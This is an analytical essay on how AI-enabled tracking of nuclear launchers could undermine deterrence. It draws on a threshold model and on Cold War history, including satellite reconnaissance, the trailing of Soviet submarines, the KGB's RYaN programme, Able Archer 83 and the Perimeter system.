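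The *Introduction* retells how, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear intruding on a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded. An officer realised the mistake before fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article from that period, Schelling argued for forces that would not have to go off "when the lights start flashing".

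Delegating launch authority guards against an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their communications. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would have fired its surviving missiles automatically if the system could not reach the political leadership. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union chose a version called Perimetr that would pass launch authority to officers in the field. Accounts differ on how Perimetr worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

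The risk is that more people can start a nuclear war, and most of them know less than the head of government about what is happening. They could mistake a failed cable or a cyberattack on a shared network for the destruction of the capital. Geist and Lohn point out that nearly automatic retaliation is the best deterrent to an attack out of the blue but is likely to lead to disaster in a crisis, when governments move nuclear forces around to send signals and need to be able to stop.

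The lagging country might respond by deliberately using nuclear weapons first on a limited scale, firing a few to stop a conventional offensive or to shock its opponent into negotiating. SIPRI notes that Russia's 2024 doctrine gives more weight to attacks from the air, explicitly including drones, as a reason for nuclear use. The leading country might not realise that the attack was limited. It would see nuclear explosions and a rival with more missiles ready, and would sharply raise its estimate of the chance of a full attack, perhaps enough to cross its own threshold for striking.

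Misunderstanding is more likely if the two countries mean different things by deterrence. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) contrasts Western ideas with a Russian tradition of coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation. Moscow might make a threat to contain a war, and Washington could see it as the start of a larger one.

Conventional fighting could cause the same confusion. Russia's Iskander launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear missiles, so an opponent destroying them to protect its airfields would also destroy part of Russia's nuclear force. Better AI targeting would make those attacks faster and more thorough, and therefore harder to distinguish from a disarming strike.

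Building more weapons takes too long to help in a crisis, but it can affect later ones. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Schelling recognised that concern about surprise attack could justify more missiles rather than the usual limits, because an attacker would have more targets to destroy.

In the threshold model, however, a larger arsenal helps less than it seems to. If a first strike destroys 95 percent of its targets, tripling the arsenal from 100 to 300 warheads raises the number of survivors from five to 15. But it also triples the attack that the leading country fears, so if harm is proportional to the number of warheads, the threshold stays at 5 percent. It rises only if the attacker runs short of weapons or if extra warheads eventually stop adding damage. If 100 warheads already do all possible harm,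 15 survivors would raise the threshold in the right-hand column from 40 percent to about 56 percent. A larger arsenal also gives the lagging country more weapons to guard and may let it threaten the leading country's forces in return. Sarmat has this drawback because a vulnerable silo missile with many warheads most benefits whichever side fires first.

### Belief, secrecy and confidence in AI

Every quantity in the model is an estimate. The leading country acts on the number of weapons it thinks would survive, and the lagging country reacts to what it thinks the leading country believes. If a program predicted that five weapons would survive when 50 actually would, the error would lower the proportional threshold from 50 percent to 5 percent even though no weapons had been destroyed.

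Geist and Lohn reached a similar conclusion after RAND held three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. They argue that a system for tracking launchers only has to be *perceived* as capable to be destabilising, and that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does. They don't spell out their reason for the second claim, but a plausible one is that a nearly effective system leaves the rival able to respond and both sides unsure of the result.

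Workshop participants disagreed about whether such a system would work. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate realistic fakes, thought the defender would always be able to fool the software. If these specialists could not settle the question, a government trying to assess a rival's secret programme is unlikely to do so.

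Secrecy makes this worse. A country that has learned to recognise its rival's launchers cannot demonstrate the ability without helping the rival, because one published image or location might reveal which disguise had failed, and the launcher crews would change it. The country therefore has a strong reason to keep the ability secret, so it cannot use it openly to put pressure on the rival.

A country that cannot find its rival's weapons also cannot easily reassure the rival of this. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody can prove that no classified computer holds a program for recognizing them. Schelling thought that a country with no plan for a surprise attack should want its enemy to see that it has none, even if this means giving up some military secrecy. Showing this is easier with bombers, whose crews and fuel trucks are visible, than with software. Military planners who have to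 guess will usually assume the worst, so the lagging rival may react as if the gap were much larger than it is.

The leading country can also misjudge its own system. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how people trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn from experience what it can do. He expects the greatest danger in the early stage, when a government might take more risks in a crisis because it believes AI has improved its surveillance more than it actually has.

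There is some experimental evidence for this kind of overconfidence. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse than people without the aid, because they missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right. An intelligence analyst sorting satellite images is in much the same position as those participants, though a head of government with a room full of advisers is not.

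The problem would probably start in intelligence analysis. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that using AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority. A mistake about how many launchers the software had found could therefore reach a president in an ordinary intelligence assessment, with no sign of how much of the assessment came from a machine.

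Better AI may not solve this. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) predicts that more capable systems will make fewer routine errors but will mislead people more convincingly when they are wrong. Leaders would have good reason to trust a system that was nearly always right. But the success of a disarming strike depends on avoiding rare errors, and people stop looking for those when a system has a good record.

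Horowitz notes that officials can also trust AI too little, and may ignore a good system when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. He argues that governments confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI in their own nuclear systems. If so, a counterforce gap gives the lagging country the most reason to speed up its warning and launch decisions with AI, even though it is behind in using the technology.

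### Reasons to think a gap might be safe

Many analysts doubt that any government would trust a disarming strike it could never test. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong in a hunt for mobile launchers that an attacker would hesitate. This is good reason to believe that a calm government would not start a nuclear war just because its software had improved.

A strike's poor prospects are a weaker reason to expect calm in a crisis. The model compares striking with waiting, so a government that thought an attack was likely might strike even if it expected the strike to go badly, because waiting could seem worse. The lagging country's response also does not depend on whether its rival is really willing to attack, so it may put its missiles on alert against a strike that the rival has already rejected as hopeless.

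A more optimistic argument is that superiority prevents crises from getting that far. Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, defended this view in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of war until one gives in. The country that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk, so the other should back down first. Using 52 observations from nuclear crises, he found that countries with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to get their way. Geist and Lohn accept part of this reasoning. They think a country feared for its ability to destroy its rival's weapons might "win" a crisis before any open confrontation.

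Supporters of the nuclear revolution view reply that superiority matters little once both sides can do terrible damage. Zatsepina traces the argument to Kenneth Waltz, who thought that governments could easily calculate what nuclear weapons would do to them and so would behave cautiously.

The table's two columns capture much of this dispute. If harm is proportional to the number of surviving warheads, cutting that number from 50 to five removes nine-tenths of the harm, and Kroenig's leading country can indeed push harder. Waltz is closer to the truth if the first few warheads do most of the harm, because the same cut then prevents much less of it. Large countries concentrate their people and governments in a limited number of cities, so the second assumption seems more realistic for small numbers of large warheads.

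The historical evidence is inconclusive. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to change its behaviour. They found that threats from nuclear powers were no more likely to succeed than others. Their question differs from Kroenig's, because many of the targets had no nuclear weapons and a crisis can end well for a country that has made no such threat. Kroenig drew on a small number of crises, and he counted warheads rather than the share of a rival's force that a country could destroy. Stronger countries may also choose to confront rivals they expect to give way.

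Even if Kroenig is right that superiority makes the leading country more likely to win a crisis, it could also make a disaster more likely. The lagging country might back down in nine crises out of ten but put its weapons on alert in all ten. A government that expects its opponent to yield may also enter crises it would otherwise have avoided.

Better intelligence could calm both sides, because the same satellites that find launchers can show that nobody is preparing to fire them. The *Introduction* suggests that AI could help officials pick out real signals in large amounts of data, and Horowitz adds that recognising a missile launch sooner would leave more time to think. Zatsepina is sceptical, arguing that such benefits depend on transparent software, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have.

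Her objection is too broad, since a country does not need its rival's trust to learn from its own satellites that an alarm is false. But the benefit would go mainly to the country with the better intelligence, and that intelligence also lowers its threshold for striking first. Suppose that better surveillance cuts the leading country's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked from 10 percent to 2 percent, and cuts the number of its rival's weapons that would survive a first strike from 50 to five. If harm is proportional to the number of surviving weapons, the leading country's threshold falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. It still prefers to wait, but the margin between its estimate and its threshold has shrunk from 40 percentage points to three, and a single ambiguous warning could raise the estimate to the threshold. Under the table's other assumption, the margin is still 38 points.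 Meanwhile, the lagging country has less reason to feel safe and no better view of what its rival is doing.

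## The American intelligence lead over the Soviet Union, 1956 to 1989

The United States spent much of the Cold War learning to find nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union was trying to hide. Its intelligence lead is the closest historical parallel to a counterforce gap caused by AI, and enough records are now public to follow how each side responded. Austin Long and Brendan Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the lead was larger than most scholars realised and that it made Soviet retaliatory forces less safe.

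Outside experts had underestimated American intelligence before. In the early 1950s most strategists at RAND thought the Soviet Union was too large and secretive for anyone to locate its bomber bases. Two of their colleagues, Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, had access to intelligence that the others lacked and knew this was wrong. American interrogators had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had collected maps and technical drawings of military sites. Marshall complained in 1960 that RAND had repeatedly looked like "a set of babes in the woods" to Air Force officers who knew the facts.

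### Spy planes, satellites and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s many American officials feared a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in long-range bombers. The U-2, a spy plane that flew higher than Soviet fighters could reach, began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956, and its photographs showed no such lead. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, officials began to fear a "missile gap". U-2 photographs showed no sign of a crash programme to build intercontinental missiles, but they covered only part of the country, so nobody could rule out missiles elsewhere.

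The Soviet Union took almost four years to stop the U-2 flights, which ended when a Soviet missile shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite returned film from orbit, where Soviet air defences could not reach it. Over the following months, Corona satellites photographed the whole Soviet Union.

Corona ended the missile-gap scare by showing that the United States was well ahead. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. The American war plan, by contrast, called for about 3,400 nuclear weapons. Soviet bombers were no more ready than the missiles; Marshall had noted in 1960 that their crews needed six to eight hours just to load the aircraft.

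This knowledge arrived during the crisis over West Berlin. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given the West until December to settle the city's status, and in August East Germany had begun building its wall. Officials expected a full-force American attack under the existing war plan to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, proposed studying a much smaller first strike against Soviet bombers and long-range missiles. He thought the initial attack might kill fewer than a million people and leave Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities.

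Kaysen assumed that the Soviet Union had at most eight intercontinental missile sites, of which the United States could then target only four. He wrote that anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could survive and reach American targets. A few megatons exploding on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people.

The probabilities in the existing war plan support his caution. Its planners estimated an average 87 percent chance that at least one weapon would explode at each aim point. Kaysen allowed 16 aim points for the missile sites. If each had an independent 87 percent chance of being hit, the chance of hitting all 16 would have been about 11 percent. The United States could not count on destroying all of the missiles, even though they were few, fixed and unprotected.

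American commanders felt unsafe despite the American lead. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told President Kennedy on 20 September that he doubted the estimate of 20 launch pads and feared a surprise attack. He recommended that, if nuclear war became inevitable, the United States strike first, once it had located the key Soviet weapons. Kaysen also worried that leaders might refuse to accept that an alarm was false, because American bombers that had been launched and recalled would need about eight hours before they could take off again.

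Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, writes that Kennedy briefly considered the first-strike proposal but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff tacitly rejected the proposal in October. Kennedy instead used the intelligence lead for diplomacy. On 21 October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States had enough intelligence on the Soviet Union to discount Khrushchev's boasts about missiles. Khrushchev had dropped his Berlin deadline four days earlier, so the speech cannot explain that decision, but it publicly exposed his bluff. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*, Kennedy's team also hinted that it might use nuclear weapons first.

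Within a year the Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba. It had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but many shorter-range ones that could reach American cities from Cuba. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that Moscow suspected Washington of finding a first strike attractive, and that the deployment of American Jupiter missiles in Turkey increased this suspicion. The Jupiters were exposed and slow to fire, like the missiles Ellsberg described in his 1960 warning. Senator Claiborne Pell had compared Turkey with Cuba in a memo that reached Kennedy in May 1961.

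Schwarz's argument is plausible, though his statement that the administration had "strongly considered" a first strike is hard to reconcile with Burr's account. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, whose government the United States had tried to overthrow with an exile invasion in April 1961. Troops and conventional weapons might have been enough for that. The exposed weakness of the Soviet missile force helps to explain why he sent nuclear missiles that could hit American cities.

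During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Corona photographs showed that Soviet strategic forces were at low readiness, and U-2 flights located missile sites on the island. Even so, General Walter Sweeney, who would have directed an air attack on Cuba, told Kennedy he could not guarantee that hundreds of sorties on the first day would destroy every missile. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles from Cuba and spent most of the decade making its nuclear force harder to destroy. It put missiles in hardened silos and more of them on submarines, and it cut its launch time in a crisis from hours to minutes. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, considers the Soviet force of 1962 "woefully inadequate" at surviving an attack, but thinks it had become much more survivable by the end of the 1960s, when it was about as large as the American force. Among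 the official American war studies in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the early ones projected that the United States would prevail in a nuclear war, while the final report described a "nuclear stalemate".

### Following missile submarines

Satellites could photograph airfields and silos but not submarines under the sea, so the US Navy listened for them. Its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) was a network of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the seabed. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between, and a noise trapped there can travel hundreds of miles without fading much. Signal processing separated the sound of a submarine's machinery from other ocean noise.

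SOSUS gave only a rough position, so aircraft or another submarine had to search the area before the information went out of date. Aircraft dropped floating hydrophones and compared what they picked up. Owen Cote, a historian of this effort at MIT, writes in *The Third Battle* that pinpointing the submarine was the weakest part of the search by aircraft. It took great skill, which ordinary crews lost when the US Navy moved their members to new jobs. In 1961 the navy set up a special force to learn to work with SOSUS expertly, then spread its crews among the other squadrons. The Soviet navy would not have gained this experience by copying the hydrophones, which fits Horowitz's theory that the need for organisational change slows the spread of a military innovation.

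Geography helped the Americans find Soviet missile submarines. Most were based in the western Soviet Union, and their early missiles had short ranges. To threaten the United States, they had to enter the Atlantic between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States and its allies could wait for them. The first Soviet nuclear submarines were also noisy. Between 1958 and 1968 the Soviet Union deployed 55 of them, including eight of the Hotel class, which carried ballistic missiles. The Yankee class, which followed in the late 1960s with 16 missiles on each boat, had to make the same journey.

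American attack submarines met these boats as they came through and followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. If an American crew lost contact, SOSUS and aircraft could often find the Soviet submarine again. Trailing was so common that American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970. An earlier version of *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) calls the period from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time".

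A navy that could trail all of an enemy's missile submarines at once could try to sink them all at the start of a war. Public records do not show how close the Americans came to this. Trailing each Soviet boat took at least one American submarine, and a single Yankee-class submarine that escaped could still fire 16 missiles. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1983 that no navy could secretly trail an entire fleet for long, because the other side would find countermeasures.

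Long and Green answer with the recollections of Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s. He said the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew which were in port and which were at sea. He felt "very comfortable" that he could do serious damage to the missile submarines at short notice. Jeremiah had seen secret reports that Garwin may not have seen, but he was describing his own command's success, and his claim was never tested in war.

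The main Soviet response was the Delta-class submarine, which appeared in the early 1970s. Its missiles could hit the United States from waters near Soviet ports, so the submarines no longer had to pass the chokepoint. Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect them in areas that Western analysts called bastions. The water there was too shallow for sound to travel in the deep layer that SOSUS depended on. By May 1978, the CIA's *The Role of Interdiction at Sea in Soviet Naval Strategy and Operations* included support for missile submarines among the Soviet navy's missions.

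This response took more than a decade, counting from the first Hotel-class submarines. It may not have been only a response to American tracking, because a longer range has other advantages and the Soviet Union was already developing the Delta's missile in the mid-1960s.

The Soviet Union took longer to make its submarines quieter, needing about ten years even after a spy in the US Navy had provided a warning. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and recruited others before his arrest in 1985. The secrets helped Moscow understand how easily the Americans were following its submarines, and gave it a reason to spend heavily on quieting them. Cote dates "acoustic parity", when American submarines had lost much of their advantage in hearing their opponents first, to the years from 1980 to 1990.

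The Americans adapted too, building ships that towed long lines of hydrophones nearer to the bastions, and their submarines could still detect a Delta as it left port. Long thinks American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War, and then only modestly. This seems to conflict with parity from 1980, but the two historians may be measuring different things. New Soviet submarines could be nearly as quiet as American ones while the Soviet fleet still contained many older, louder boats and the United States still had better sensors and allied bases.

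The threat to the bastions mattered even without fighting, because Soviet forces guarding missile submarines were not free to attack Western shipping or aircraft carriers. Long and Green also see the Soviet response as evidence that Moscow took American tracking seriously. This is probably better evidence than Jeremiah's confidence, because Soviet planners could draw on Walker's information.

### The search for mobile missiles

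As more accurate American missiles made Soviet silos less safe, the Soviet Union turned to mobile missiles. In 1985 it deployed the SS-25, carried on road vehicles, and was developing the SS-24, carried on trains. In July of that year, an American presidential directive ordered the development "on an urgent basis" of a way to attack such missiles. According to an official history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the United States had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of these missiles.

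This was a goal for damage limitation. If the Soviet Union had 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, an attack that met the goal would leave between 25 and 50. With 25 survivors, the threshold model gives a threshold of 25 percent if every warhead does equal harm, and about 65 percent if the first five do 40 percent of the harm. At the higher threshold, American leaders would have had to think a Soviet attack more likely than not before striking first looked better than waiting. The calculation leaves out Soviet missiles in silos and submarines.

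Much of the American effort relied on signals intelligence, the interception of radio and other transmissions. An SS-25 and its vehicle weighed more than 100 tons, so only some roads could bear them. They travelled with command and supply vehicles that might communicate by radio. Analysts could hope to learn where the launchers usually went by comparing intercepted messages with satellite photographs over several years.

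Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how well this worked. Censors removed two pages on mobile missiles from the NSA history before releasing it. A Russian officer wrote in 1993 that American satellites had located the missile trains by intercepting coded radio traffic, but he was repeating Western press reports, so his account is not independent confirmation. The historian Matthew Aid also reports that the NSA intercepted the trains' communications, but intercepting a signal does not necessarily reveal exactly where it came from. The US Navy's satellites, which located ships by their transmissions, could narrow a position only to an area several kilometres across, and Long and Green doubt that this method would have been enough against launchers.

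The other large project was the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, a stealthy drone designed to fly high over the Soviet Union and watch the launchers continuously. It was very expensive. The government cancelled it after the Cold War ended, before it entered service.

As part of the same effort, an early AI project tried to use expert systems, which are programs that follow rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Geist and Lohn describe this late-1980s research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. Its software would have turned reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 stealth bomber crews to attack mobile launchers. It would not have controlled any nuclear weapons.

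Maven does a similar job today. The AI of the 1980s rarely worked well outside laboratories, and the drone that was supposed to supply the launchers' positions was never ready. Geist and Lohn think the complete set of systems, which the United States never built, would have severely challenged the survivability of the Soviet arsenal.

The weapons also arrived late. An Air Force analysis in 1988 found that new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten missiles to just under 12 minutes, but the force received the improved system only in the 1990s. The B-2 first flew in 1989, and there were serious doubts that it could get through Soviet air defences. When the Cold War ended, the United States could probably overhear some mobile missile units but had few ways to act quickly enough on what it heard.

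The Soviet Union collapsed before it had to respond to a completed American system. It did apparently fix a different weakness that American eavesdroppers had found. According to one account that Long and Green cite, the flaw would have let the United States block orders from the Soviet high command to its nuclear forces. This would have especially alarmed a government that feared a surprise attack, as the Soviet leadership did in the early 1980s, because even missiles that survived might never have received an order to fire.

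### How vulnerable Soviet forces really were

Long and Green make a strong case that scholars underestimated American intelligence. Aerial and satellite photographs settled the argument about fixed bases, and collisions at sea leave little doubt that American submarines were following Soviet ones. The evidence on mobile missiles is much weaker. The 50 to 75 percent figure was a requirement, and no public document shows that the United States met it.

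Secrecy could be hiding failures as well as successes. The NSA history reports that by 1989 the agency's code-breakers were using their new equipment "to very telling effect", but the agency was describing its own work. Intelligence officers and admirals also had reasons to remember expensive programmes as worthwhile. Until someone can read the missing pages, they are not evidence for either side of the argument.

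Long and Green take no position on whether an American counterforce strike would have worked at any time in the Cold War, because finding the weapons was only one of the difficulties. Leitenberg (2026) lists several others, including unreliable missiles, inaccuracy and "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys another arriving nearby. The victim could also launch on warning. By the later Cold War, Soviet crews could fire within minutes in a crisis, so an attacker that knew the location of every silo might still have hit empty ones.

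The size of the Soviet arsenal was another obstacle. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of them would have left about 500, enough to devastate every large American city. Destroying 95 percent of 600 warheads, roughly China's present total, would leave 30. Long and Green therefore think better intelligence matters more against today's smaller arsenals than it did against the Soviet one.

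How long an intelligence lead lasted depended partly on whether the Soviet Union knew about it. The Kennedy administration announced its lead in missiles and faced a Soviet response in Cuba within a year. The US Navy kept its tracking of Soviet submarines secret, and Moscow learned much of what it knew about the tracking from a spy. Even after the Soviet Union learned of a lead, it needed years to design and build silos and quiet submarines. A country facing a rival with better AI might respond much faster if new camouflage or stricter radio silence were enough, but it would need as long as the Soviet Union did if it had to replace its submarines.

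## Soviet fears of a surprise attack and the 1983 war scare

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders believed their country was falling behind the United States, and some feared that Washington would use its lead to attack without warning. Historians still disagree about how dangerous this fear became. The fullest official account, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used records from across the Soviet bloc to argue that Moscow never expected an attack in the autumn of 1983.

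### What Moscow feared

The Soviet nuclear force was huge, but much of it was easy to destroy. No bombers stood ready for immediate take-off. Only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were normally at sea, and Moscow knew from the Walker spy ring how well the US Navy could follow them. The Soviet Union therefore depended on its missiles in silos, and crews could launch almost all of them within minutes. The United States was developing the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, which Moscow thought accurate enough to destroy silos, so the Soviet Union might have to launch its missiles before the American ones landed.

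Retaliation therefore depended on early warning, which the Soviet Union had just improved. New radars and satellites had increased the warning time for American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. Then NATO prepared to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. The Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes.

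The Soviets feared that the Pershing II would kill the few people who could order retaliation. NATO planned to deploy only 108 of the missiles, far too few to destroy more than a thousand Soviet silos. The advisory board gives the missile's range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with a range of 2,500 kilometres, an accuracy of 30 metres and a warhead that could penetrate the ground.

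Soviet officials also worried more generally about American computing. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that small children in America played with computers, while his own defence ministry did not have one in every office. Advisers had persuaded Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB before becoming Soviet leader in November 1982, that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in science and economic power.

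The board thought that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have been several times the number needed to devastate every large American city, which optimists about deterrence would consider more than enough to deter an attack. But Soviet planners also wanted to destroy military targets, and 1,500 warheads were too few to do both.

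### RYaN

The KGB responded with a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The name covered both a search by intelligence officers abroad for signs that NATO was preparing to strike and a computer model that compared the overall strength of the two superpowers.

According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items of economic, military and political data, reportedly based on the factors Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date. The United States always had a score of 100. The model's designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and preferred 70, but by 1984 the Soviet score had dropped to 45. If it had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leadership that they could not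 guarantee the country's security.

The score of 45 dates from 1984, and the board gives none for November 1983, the month of the supposed crisis. The board's report contains a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of its score falling below 40, but censors have deleted the start of that sentence, so readers cannot tell who made the claim or how reliable the source was. The board found no evidence that the Politburo, the ruling committee, had made any plans based on the score.

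The model was also a poor guide to whether Soviet retaliation would work, because its score was based on total national power rather than on how many weapons would survive an attack. The score could fall because the American economy had grown, even if no Soviet missile had become easier to destroy. KGB analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might attack, so any sign of Soviet decline in the model counted as a warning of war.

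The search for signs of an attack became a top priority for the KGB in 1981. According to a February 1983 directive, NATO would need an estimated seven to ten days between a preliminary decision and the strike, which gave officers abroad some time to notice preparations. They were to look for signs such as unusually full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB's London office had to report every two weeks even if it had found nothing.

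None of the London officers working on the problem believed an attack was close, but they sent alarming material because Moscow wanted it. In March 1984 they forwarded a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. Moscow also praised them for a report on a local appeal for blood donors. The board describes a cycle in which leaders' anxiety led to more reports, which increased the anxiety.

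Miles replies that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Soviet and East German officials were arguing about which signs to count and did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. (The 40,000 items probably belonged to the balance-of-power model instead.) About a month before the November exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about the programme had not yet been made.

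Miles's documents from the time are better evidence of whether the system was ready than the board's secondhand reports are. They are less useful for judging whether Soviet leaders were afraid. A government would be unlikely to have its spies monitor blood drives unless somebody senior took the possibility of an attack seriously.

### The false alarm of 26 September

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Less than four weeks later, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites signaled that the United States had launched missiles. If the warning was correct, the missiles would arrive within about 25 minutes.

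The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* repeats the popular story that Petrov averted a panicked retaliation by not telling his superiors. According to Miles, Petrov did tell the General Staff, which immediately accepted his conclusion. Miles argues that officers who lived in fear of a surprise attack would have challenged it.

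That inference is weaker than it looks if Petrov correctly remembered that the signal showed five missiles, though Miles describes it as a "mass launch". Five missiles made no sense as a disarming strike, even to an officer who expected one. A false alarm showing hundreds of missiles would have been a much stronger test of what the General Staff believed.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. In that year's script, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. The staff tried out new communication procedures and moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at a high alert level. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. Soviet planners had reason to be suspicious of exercises,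 because their own war plans used an exercise as cover for an attack.

The board considered the Soviet reaction unprecedented. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet air units suspended all flights except reconnaissance, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Some units put aircraft on 30-minute readiness around the clock and assigned them priority targets. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe to report on increased alert at American bases and to check for signs of a nuclear attack. But Western intelligence detected nothing like the mobilisation it would have expected before a general war.

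American commanders saw only part of this at the time. They noticed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany only after the suspension of flights had lasted nearly a week, and other reports of raised readiness came weeks after the exercise. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. The board calls this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he did not know how worried Soviet leaders might be.

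The US government took years to reconsider what had happened. The National Security Archive has published a CIA analysis from December 1983 concluding that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. Two formal intelligence estimates in 1984 also judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. Between the two estimates, CIA director William Casey sent President Reagan a more worried memorandum. Casey pointed to some Soviet measures that cost much more than propaganda would have, such as converting tractor factories to tank production and no longer using soldiers to help with the harvest.

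In 1985 Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been spying for Britain, escaped from Moscow and gave the West a fuller account of RYaN. American intelligence learned about the computer model in 1987. In a 1988 estimate, it accepted that the reports about RYaN were reliable, but put this in an annex that few officials could read. The board finished its own study more than six years after the exercise, and the public could not read it until 2015.

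### Perimeter

Andropov was gravely ill during Able Archer and died three months later. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also seriously ill and held office for only 13 months. Their health mattered because, according to the board, probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and in an extreme emergency the decision might fall to the Soviet leader alone. After confirming an attack, the leadership would have had perhaps ten minutes to confer and issue orders. If it failed to send the codes that unlocked the missiles, they could not be launched.

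Perimeter (the Perimetr system that Geist and Lohn describe) was meant to solve this problem. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, later explained how it operated. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on in advance. If officers in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the officers would launch special rockets that flew across the country, broadcasting firing orders to the surviving missiles. The system was only semi-automatic, because the officers still had to act. It reportedly entered service in 1985.

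Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who were confident that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Once they had switched it on, however, officers might mistake technical faults for an attack, a usual danger of delegating the decision to launch. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could do little to discourage an American attack on the leadership, and its main value during the Cold War was probably that it let Soviet leaders wait when a warning was uncertain.

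### How real was the danger?

The board was more cautious than many people who cite it. It had little doubt that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviet Union, but wrote that the depth of the concern was "difficult to gauge". The National Security Archive, which had fought for 12 years to get the board's report released, announced that the report showed the war scare was real. Miles accepts that relations were very tense and that some Soviet forces raised their readiness, but denies that Soviet leaders expected an attack or considered striking first.

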